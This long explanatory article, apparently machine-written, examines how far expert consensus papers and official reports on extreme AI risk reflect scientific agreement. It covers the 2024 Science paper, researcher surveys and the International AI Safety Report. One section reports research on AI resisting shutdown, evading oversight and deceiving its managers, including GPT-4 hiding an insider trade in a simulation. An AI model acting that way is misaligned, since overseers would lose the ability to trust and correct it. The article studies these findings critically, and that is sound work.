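# Consensus papers and expert reports on extreme AI risk led by senior academics

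## What makes agreement among experts count as scientific consensus

In consensus papers and expert reports on extreme AI risk, groups of senior academics set out how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and what governments and companies should do about it. Nearly all of these documents date from 2023 or later. Some are journal articles that the academics wrote on their own initiative. Others are official assessments that a government or the United Nations commissioned, usually with a well-known scientist as chair. Readers have to judge how far each document represents the view of a scientific field rather than just the views of its authors.

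Extreme risks are possible harms from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. These authors worry about AI that can do many kinds of task (general-purpose AI), such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. They worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Dissenting scientists are researchers who reject the weight placed on extreme risk in these documents, or the claim that experts agree on it.

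Three policy ideas also recur. The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late to act. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified safety measure if testers find a specified dangerous capability. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

### Eminent people, a whole field, and an official finding

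A consensus paper is an article whose authors sign it by name and present its claims as their shared expert view, without a commission from any government. One of the best known appeared in the Policy Forum of the journal *Science*, which publishes articles on policy rather than research papers. Such a paper is good evidence of what its authors think but much weaker evidence of what anyone else thinks, because the organisers choose whom to ask, people who disagree don't sign, and readers can't see how many refused. Open letters have the same weakness, including the one-sentence statement of 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

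Agreement across a field involves thousands of people, most of whom sign no public statement. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), gives the example of HIV as the cause of AIDS. A few scientists deny it, but researchers build on it, universities teach it as fact and the deniers get almost no hearing. Miller counts this as consensus and argues against requiring unanimity. That requirement would rule out nearly every existing consensus. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6% (0.95^100), while the chance that more than 90 accept it is about 97%.

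Miller also takes consensus to require less than shared belief. Members of a group need only agree to let a claim stand as the group's position and to reason from it, whatever they privately think. A text with dozens of authors may therefore include claims that some of them don't believe.

An expert assessment is a commissioned report that summarises existing research for governments under agreed rules. It may find that researchers agree or that they disagree. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stated that its writers "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The advisers include an Expert Advisory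 Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Being listed in that report is therefore weaker evidence of a person's opinions than signing a consensus paper, though the report may well be the better guide to the literature.

Officially backed reports can also hide disagreement among experts. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement and hid their major disagreements about what doses were safe. Miller, who takes the case from John Beatty, says they did this because they feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves if the biologists looked divided, and because they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

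### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Miller asks when an outsider who cannot check a claim, and sees only that the experts agree on it, may infer that the claim is probably true. Aviezer Tucker had already argued, in *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), that consensus is neither sufficient nor necessary for presuming knowledge. Miller answers that the inference is fair when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, which requires ruling out other explanations. The experts might be right by luck, they might share a bias that they have little chance of correcting, or they might have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth of the claim, as the geneticists did in 1956. Miller sets three conditions, all of which must hold, that are meant to exclude these explanations.

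The social calibration condition requires that all parties use "the same evidential standards, formalism and ontological schemes". That is, they must agree on what counts as evidence, use the same mathematics or notation, and start from the same basic picture of what the world contains. Miller's example of failure is the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. Delegates could all sign it because each country could interpret terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" in its own way. Miller does not require full agreement on interpretation. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means but calculate with the same equations, so they have a consensus on what the equations predict but not on the metaphysics.

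The next condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that the consensus must rest on "varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree with each other". The history of peptic ulcers shows why counting the experts who agree is not enough. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. Separate pressures had pushed them towards this error. An influential paper of 1954 had seemed to refute the bacterial theory, accepted physiology made the stomach look too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little interest in a one-time cure while they sold patented antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to make his colleagues reconsider. Miller says "apparent" because scientists have no neutral, agreed method for adding up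 evidence of different kinds. He instead requires that the group not ignore or suppress evidence that seems to contradict the consensus.

The remaining condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, in which population and chemical studies apparently agree, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded all of them. The evidence still looks varied, but industry money explains the agreement better than knowledge does. A trustworthy consensus would have to include researchers with different funders, and both smokers and non-smokers. For AI, the obvious checks are who employs the authors and who funds their research. These interests can bias the authors in either direction, since some money comes from companies with a product to sell and some from philanthropists who already believe the risk is grave.

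Groups can meet each condition to varying degrees, and Miller claims only that the more fully a group meets them, the more likely its consensus is to be based on knowledge.

### How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works

The usual model for an official assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member governments. Its authors assess what other scientists have published, and the IPCC does no research of its own.

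Governments and observer organisations nominate experts to write IPCC reports. The bureau of each working group, a committee of scientists elected by member governments, then selects the authors. It looks first for expertise, but also for a spread of regions, both men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have served before. The IPCC does not pay the authors. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors.

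IPCC authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments then review a second draft. The authors have to answer every comment, and separate review editors check that they have. The 2021 volume drew more than 78,000 comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

The authors also follow a written guide to expressing uncertainty. They rate the evidence for each main finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to derive a level of confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. When they can quantify a probability, they use fixed terms, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Readers can therefore see the level of agreement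 on each finding separately from the strength of the evidence, which a list of signatures under an article does not show.

In the last stage, which is political, government delegates must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers, the short document that ministers are likely to read. Authors attend and can object to wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole and do not edit them. Critics complain that line-by-line approval waters down the summary, but governments find it hard to disown a text that their own delegates approved.

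The IPCC does fairly well on Miller's conditions by design. Its guide to confidence terms enforces common standards, and its selection rules produce at least some diversity, but no procedure can supply converging evidence. Climate scientists can compare their models with thermometer records, ice cores, satellite measurements and the physics of radiation. For superhuman AI, there is no record of past losses of control from which to estimate a frequency. Experiments on present systems, incidents and theoretical arguments provide evidence about individual steps that could lead to a loss of control, and conclusions about the overall risk depend a good deal on how that evidence is combined.

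### Where AI researchers stood

The split included some of the field's most honored researchers. The 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, went to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's general-purpose AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he and Bengio both signed the statement on extinction. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed fears of an AI takeover as preposterous. Hinton has not softened his view since. In September 2026 NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported his remark to the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him.

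Their disagreement more plausibly comes from how they reason from present systems to future ones than from a difference in competence or in knowledge of neural networks. If so, they lack the shared standards of evidence that social calibration requires, and more signatures on either side would not create them.

Three laureates are a poor sample of the field. The fullest figures for the wider field come from a series of four surveys, the latest of which is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. The 352 researchers who replied that first year assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5% for the worst, "extremely bad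 (e.g. human extinction)".

The 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. A mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

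In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, many optimists and pessimists saw some chance of an extreme outcome opposite to the one they expected. The survey found that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

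AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. These details come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Three versions of the question together drew 1,489 answers, with 51% of respondents at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. Opinion probably shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift can double the median, and the mean moved by only about two points.

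Nobody knows what the 90% who did not respond think. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about who answered, but people with strong fears may still have been more likely to reply than people with none. The newest sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it was drawn. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

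Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objection that asking about extinction in these terms inflates the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method responds that the 2023 survey used four different questions about extinction-like outcomes, of which three had a median of 5% and one a median of 10%. This answers the charge that a single loaded phrase produced the result. But the question with the 10% median asked about extinction through human inability to control AI, which cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. The people who got this narrower question still gave the higher median.

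The timing forecasts vary in the same way, and by more. In the newest survey, respondents gave even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave even odds that every occupation will be automated only by 2098, although the two outcomes sound nearly the same. The surveyors say they cannot fully explain the gap. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

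Miller draws on the philosopher Steve Fuller, who calls agreement among people polled separately an "accidental consensus". Each person answers for their own reasons and may understand the question differently, and rewording the question can change the result. Miller accepts that such agreement is not a sign of knowledge. The AI Impacts surveys are therefore decent evidence that worry about extinction extends well beyond a few famous people, but poor evidence that the true probability is close to 10%.

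One way to go further than a poll is to let the experts see each other's reasons. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with 272 experts from 37 countries in a study published in June 2026, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the procedure. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk anonymously over three rounds, reading their peers' reasoning and revising their answers between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, but the definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than mass death or extinction. Their answers varied widely when they were asked for their top three concerns, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%.

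Extinction is not the main concern of most AI researchers. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Somebody can consistently put a 10% chance on disaster and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes, so the two results do not conflict. But they show how much the field's apparent mood depends on whether the questioner mentions extinction first.

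Agreement is broadest on the need for more safety research. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it had. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a similar survey, found that 68% did, but its broad description of safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which few engineers would oppose. By December 2024, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. Respondents were divided on the speed of development. Asked what global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than at present, 29% the present pace and 34% slower. Scientists who call for a slowdown therefore have much less support among these respondents than those who call for more safety research.

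## The 2024 Science paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 other academics argued in a four-page *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, that companies might within a decade or two build AI systems that outperform people in many critical domains, and that people could then permanently lose control of them. They also set out what governments and companies should do about this risk.

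### From preprint to journal article

Both versions of the paper came out just before an international AI safety summit. The first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), had 24 authors. They released it on 24 October 2023, according to a notice of the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2023), the Berkeley research centre of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The first summit opened eight days later at Bletchley Park in England. Russell, a co-author, told TIME that governments had accepted that the risks were real and were asking AI researchers what to do, and that the paper was an answer. *Science* published the revised version online on 20 May 2024, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul.

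The authors changed a good deal in those seven months. They put the word "extreme" in the title, and Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, joined them. The main changes of substance were these:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How AI might acquire bad goals | Malicious actors, or well-meaning developers by accident, since nobody knows how to align AI reliably; the risk is greater if developers neglect safety testing to win the AI race | Adds two technical causes: flawed reward signals and incomplete training data |
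| Who has to show what | Regulators test frontier systems for dangerous capabilities | Developers must also show that their plans keep risks acceptable |
| When strict rules apply | Standards depend on what a model can do | Rules take effect automatically at capability milestones, and relax if progress slows |
| Emergency powers | Governments can pause development | Governments can halt development and deployment |

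The May version would require much more of developers. Some of the changes probably followed new research, since that version cites several studies published between January and April 2024, including one on how to write safety cases for advanced AI.

### The authors and their credentials

Based on the affiliations in the October text, plus Darrell's, seven of the 25 authors worked in Canada, seven in the United States, four in Britain, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. None worked in Africa, Latin America or India. Seventeen were at Berkeley, Toronto, Oxford, Tsinghua or the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

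Nineteen of the paper's 25 authors are computer scientists. The others are the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics; Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao, who study governance in China; and Ashwin Acharya of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

A co-author who posted *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* on an online forum in 2023 was proud that it had "no participation from industry". Russell told TIME that the group had tried to be reasonably free of vested interests. These claims are true only if "industry" means the companies that build frontier AI, and even then they need qualification. In the 2024 manuscript, the authors disclosed that Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and that Dawn Song was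 president of the software company Oasis Labs. Darrell and Pieter Abbeel had each co-founded an AI company, and Abbeel was a partner in an investment firm. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023. Another author joined Google DeepMind after the group wrote the manuscript.

It is hard to say which way these ties would influence the authors. Strict rules for frontier AI would cost Mobileye little, but Abbeel's investments could lose value if regulation slowed the whole sector. Some authors also had ties to efforts to regulate or test AI. David Krueger had been a research director for the British government's taskforce on frontier models and had joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

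The universities promoted the paper largely on its authors' fame. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release from the day of publication, described Geoffrey Hinton as the world's most-cited computer scientist, Song as the most-cited scholar in AI security and privacy, and Kahneman as the most-cited economist. It credited Andrew Yao with China's first Turing Award and Russell with the standard textbook on AI. It also called all 25 authors leading AI scientists, although they included a historian and a psychologist, and referred to "Nobel laureates", although Kahneman was the only one until Hinton won the physics prize that October. Oddly, Oxford left out the first author, Yoshua Bengio, who had published the interim International AI Safety Report as its chair three days earlier.

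In *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), Toronto's Vector Institute relied less on prizes and citation counts. Five of its researchers were among the authors, and it presented them as evidence of Canada's "exceptional expertise" in AI safety. Tsinghua University published a full Chinese translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* and introduced it by naming the three Turing Award winners, Bengio, Hinton and Yao, followed by Kahneman and Tsinghua's own professors.

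These people earned their prizes and citations for important work, mostly on making AI more capable or on other subjects. That record is much weaker evidence that they can forecast how AI will behave ten years from now. An Effective Altruism Forum user who recommended the article in the post *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* similarly wrote that having Bengio and Hinton as authors should not change anyone's view of whether the claims are true, but would change how policymakers read them.

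### The argument, and the evidence for each step

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins with the speed of recent progress. According to the October text, OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, but four years later AI systems could write software and give advice on intellectual topics. The paper also says that technology companies have enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. A note in the 2024 manuscript says that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022, while estimates of the cost of training GPT-4 ran from $50 million to more than $100 million. Alphabet could have paid for over a thousand such runs. These figures support the claim about money, but they leave open whether companies could get enough chips, electricity and data, and how much more capable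 the larger systems would be.

The authors argue that there is no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. AI already beats people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. It also works faster than people, absorbs more knowledge, and can run as millions of copies. They conclude that everyone "must take seriously the possibility" that general-purpose systems will outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next. The examples from narrow domains show that human ability is not a natural limit, but they don't show that companies will exceed it in all domains by any given date. The authors don't estimate the probability of this.

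"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" next argues that companies are building AI that can plan, act in the world and pursue goals, and that some of these systems will end up with goals nobody intended. The first claim was already evident in 2023, since developers had connected GPT-4 to web browsers, chemistry tools and other AI models. The *Science* text gives two mechanisms for the second. Developers train a system with a reward signal that only roughly captures what they want, so the system may learn to satisfy the signal without doing what they intended. The training data also cannot cover every situation, so the system may behave in unwanted ways in new ones.

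Researchers had demonstrated both mechanisms in small systems. In one experiment that the 2024 manuscript cites, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, and nothing in its training had revealed the difference. This is the best-supported step of the argument, although the agent's failure is very different from resisting its developers.

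The authors then argue that a capable system with bad goals could find ways around human oversight. It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, and copy itself across computer networks to avoid being shut down. They cite several kinds of evidence for this, of uneven relevance:

- A mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that in many environments the best strategy for most goals involves keeping options open, which includes not being switched off. It concerns ideal strategies, and trained systems may not follow them.
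- In the "off-switch game", a theoretical model, a machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, while one that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave it alone. Three of the model's four creators, Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Russell, are also authors of the *Science* paper.
- Ethan Perez and colleagues put written questions to language models and found that larger models more often expressed a wish to avoid being shut down. A model's answers may not predict what it does.
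- In a simulation by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid the reason from its managers.

The 2024 manuscript also cites results that were reassuring at the time. Megan Kinniment and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the kinds of tasks needed to acquire resources and copy themselves, and the agents managed only the easiest ones. In a RAND study, teams planning a biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. These studies were worth citing, though they tested models from 2023 and provide little evidence about later ones. Their results mean that in 2024 this step was a forecast, based on theory and on separate experiments that each showed one part of the behaviour.

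The paper also describes how people could lose control without any scheming by AI. Companies, governments and armed forces might hand over important decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and because rivals are doing the same. This seems less speculative than a machine that copies itself across the world, since organisations already automate decisions to save money. The loss of control would be permanent only if people could not take the decisions back, and it is less obvious that they couldn't.

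Irreversible loss of control is the last and most conjectural step in the argument. The authors warn that without enough caution, people may permanently lose control of autonomous systems, which could result in mass death and the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity". That paragraph of the October text has no references. The claim follows if the earlier steps hold and the systems are skilled enough, but the authors offer no separate evidence for how skilled the systems would have to be or why people could not recover.

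Nearly every claim in this chain uses "may" or "could", and the paper gives no estimate of how likely the whole chain is. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of holding when the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 6% (0.5^4). At 80% each, it is about 41% (0.8^4). Two scientists could therefore agree with every sentence of the paper and still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of almost seven.

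Others have made the claims sound stronger. In its press release, the University of Oxford described "a very real chance" of an outcome that the October text said only "could" happen. Some later writers have gone further, citing the *Science* article to argue that human extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligent AI, though its 25 authors never called it that.

### What the authors want companies and governments to do

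"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on "safety and ethical use". An estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Hadfield described the proposed spending as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", though a company that spent one-third on safety and the rest on capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities. In October the authors gave no calculation to support the one-third figure. "Ethical use" is also vague enough that a company could count a lot of ordinary product work, such as filters for offensive content, towards the target.

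"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for research on how to check the work of systems that can produce false but convincing answers, how to make systems behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and how to understand what goes on inside a model. It also calls for better tests for dangerous capabilities, some of which developers discover only after release.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" mainly proposes that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches agreed capability milestones and relax if progress slows. This is a clever way to handle disagreement among experts. A legislator who thinks dangerous AI is fifty years away has little reason to oppose such a rule, because they would not expect it to apply until then. But the rule works only if testers notice that a system has reached a milestone, and the authors warn that testers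 can easily miss problems with present methods.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes putting the burden of proof on developers. Before taking a risky step, a frontier developer would have to present a safety case, as companies already do in aviation, medical devices and defence software. The developer would identify the hazards, describe how it has addressed each one, and give evidence that the system will not cross certain red lines. Its claims would have to be specific enough that they could be proved wrong. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts to check the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims turned out to be false.

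Aviation regulators can judge safety cases against decades of accident records and well-understood physics, which AI lacks. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer, Krueger and two colleagues set out what an AI developer might argue instead, in work that the *Science* authors cite. A developer could argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would stop the system from causing one, or that the system would not cause one even though it could. The first argument gets harder to make as systems improve. The other two need research that the *Science* authors say is missing. In October they wrote that nobody would know how to make advanced autonomous AI safe, or how to test it properly. A strict requirement to present a safety case would therefore amount to a ban on sufficiently capable systems until that research was done. Many of them would probably accept that, but they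 don't say so.

Governments also need to know what companies are building. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for registration of frontier systems, incident reporting by developers, legal protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of supercomputer use. Outside auditors should get on-site access from the start of a model's development, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. They should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further), because this can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning misses.

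The paper recommends its strongest measures for "exceptionally capable" future systems, such as ones that could escape human control. It says governments should be ready to license the development of these systems, limit their autonomy in important social roles, halt their development and deployment if worrying capabilities appear, and require security good enough to keep out state-backed hackers. It calls for governments to build up these powers now, before they need them. Oxford's press release contrasted the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

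The paper calls on companies to make if-then commitments until laws are ready, with enough detail for outsiders to scrutinise them. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen, it will not release the model until it has put specified safeguards in place. The *Science* version adds that regulators should draw on the best of these commitments when they set standards for everyone.

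### A consensus of 25 people

The paper's abstracts use the word "consensus" inconsistently. The October abstract calls the work a "short consensus paper" and does not mention disagreement. The abstract of the 2024 manuscript keeps that phrase but also says that researchers lack consensus about "how exactly such risks arise, and how to manage them". The journal's abstract, which RAND reproduces in its record of *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), drops the phrase and mentions a lack of consensus only on how to manage the risks. Leaving out the disagreement about how the risks arise is a real loss, because how a catastrophe would happen is central to judging whether one is likely.

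The word "consensus" reappeared in the paper's publicity. The University of Oxford called the article an "expert consensus paper" in its press release, which also quoted Russell as saying, "This is a consensus paper by leading experts". The Vector Institute used the term as well.

The authors can agree with one another without the field agreeing with them, so they are not strictly contradicting themselves. But someone who reads only the press release will probably think that AI scientists in general have reached a consensus. Oxford also made a narrower claim, that no group so large and international had previously agreed on priorities for policymakers. That may well be true, but neither press release explains how the organisers picked the 25 authors or how many people refused.

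TIME described the October version as stating the consensus among AI policy researchers who already worry about extreme risks, and noted that its proposals closely matched the most popular ones in an expert survey from that May. That seems to me a roughly accurate description of the group, though not of its members' reasons for joining.

The press quotes also suggest that the authors had different worries when they signed the same text. Harari warned that AI might endanger the survival of the species. Philip Torr of Oxford expected the benefits to outweigh the harms if people are careful, and named a totalitarian state with complete control over society as one of the biggest immediate risks. Abbeel had not signed the open letters of early 2023 because he found them too alarming, and told TIME that he preferred the cautious optimism of this paper. All 25 were willing to put their names to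 the text, but, as Miller's distinction between acceptance and belief suggests, this does not mean they agree on how likely the worst outcome is.

Kahneman's case shows that authorship of the paper largely meant endorsing it. He died in March 2024, and some readers objected online that he could not have approved the final text. A co-author replied that Kahneman had approved the manuscript after peer review, before the editors' last comments, and that the other authors had no further round of approval either. Nobody in the exchange claimed that he had written much of the paper.

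### How *Science* reviews a Policy Forum article

*Science* treats Policy Forum articles as commentary, and its editors decide case by case whether to send commentary to outside reviewers. In *Engaging policy in science writing*, Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts studied all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015 and noted that many had gone through outside review. They also quoted the journal's instructions to authors: "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged."

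Outside reviewers probably read *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). Besides the co-author's remark about Kahneman, Oxford's repository and the Hebrew University's record both list the paper as peer reviewed. (Oxford's record also gives September 2023 as the acceptance date, which must be a mistake, since the manuscript cites work from 2024.) Reviewers of such an article can check whether the sources support the claims and whether the reasoning is coherent, but they have no new data or experiment to examine and cannot verify a forecast. Peer review is therefore a much stronger reason to trust the paper's facts than its predictions.

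### Reception

The paper seems to have drawn few formal replies, and the sharpest public argument came in October 2023, over licensing. Critics warned that licences would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio called this "completely false" in TIME, because only developers of the largest and most capable models would need a licence. Russell called it "utter nonsense on stilts" and pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants open every year. Bengio's answer works for a start-up with a small model, but not for a newcomer at the frontier, which would bear the same burden as the established companies with far less money. Russell's comparison is also imperfect, because a safety case costs much more than a food hygiene inspection.

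By May 2026, Scopus listed 232 citations of the paper. In the sample that Ruhl and colleagues studied, articles with a clear proposal, named actors and specific actions averaged just over 100 citations, while those with the least policy content averaged more than 250. The paper has clearly done well for an article of its kind, though the comparison somewhat overstates its success because AI is now such a large and fast-publishing field. Citation counts also include work that disputes a paper as well as work that relies on it.

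### Which proposals governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

Several of the paper's proposals became policy in some form, but its influence is hard to isolate because many of the ideas were already circulating. For instance, the AI company Anthropic had published a policy built on if-then commitments in September 2023, a month before the preprint.

If-then commitments spread the furthest. At the Seoul summit, the day after the article came out, 16 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not stay below them. They must have negotiated these commitments before the article appeared in *Science*. The commitments are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

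The European Union's AI Act has a version of the automatic trigger. Developers whose models took more than 10^25 computing operations to train must meet extra duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The law uses computing power as a proxy for capability, so it can miss a dangerous model that took less computing power to train. The Act's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, which comes close to a safety case. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market, but it cannot halt development elsewhere. In the United States, California passed a law in 2025 that requires incident reporting and protects whistleblowers.

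Governments and companies have done less to adopt the paper's more demanding proposals. The United States, Britain and the European Union do not require a licence to develop frontier AI, or give outside auditors a legal right to on-site, white-box access from the start of a model's development. No leading company is known to spend one-third of its AI research budget on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI, but it broke up the team responsible in May 2024, days before the *Science* article appeared.

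## The first International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2025

Nine days after Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors released the first version of "Managing extreme AI risks", the British government announced that he would chair an official assessment of much the same risks. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and the full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. The version of the paper published in *Science* argued for licences and for a power to halt AI development, but as chair Bengio had to summarise other people's research and record where experts disagreed, without making recommendations.

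### How Britain chose the chair

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed an expert panel on AI a week before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that the founding of the IPCC had inspired the idea and that "the whole international community" had now agreed to it.

Official accounts differ on what the other countries agreed to. The formal statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), records that they agreed to support a report and that Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it. Another UK government summary records only that they welcomed "the UK's initiative". In a press release, the UK government announced that the countries had agreed that the "Godfather of AI" would lead the work. Britain probably chose Bengio without objection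 from the other countries, which is closer to the two more cautious accounts.

Officials justified choosing Bengio by citing his reputation. Sunak called him a Turing Prize winner and "godfather of AI", the formal statement mentioned his seat on a United Nations scientific board, and a minister told the UK Parliament that he was a pioneer. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, also listed his professorship and research chair in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. Neither Sunak's speech nor the formal statement mentioned that he had just published a paper arguing that AI might cause human extinction, or that he had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that May. He was a sensible choice, since few scientists were as respected by so many governments. But he had already taken a side on the most disputed question in the assessment, so its fairness would depend heavily on the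 rules and the people around him.

The writers had a narrow mandate to review research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without doing new research, and to finish before the next summit. They were not asked to weigh the benefits of AI, which shaped the report's tone.

### Who writes, who advises and who decides

The UK government published the rules for the report on 1 February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the chair "ultimate responsibility" and the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and a group of senior advisers, who guide the writers. A secretariat in Britain's AI Safety Institute handles the administration and suggests writers to him.

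Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates one member, and the panel must meet at least twice per report and comment on drafts. Members advise the chair but have no veto. A UK government press release from the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, listed 32 members, from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined by the full edition, bringing the panel to 33.

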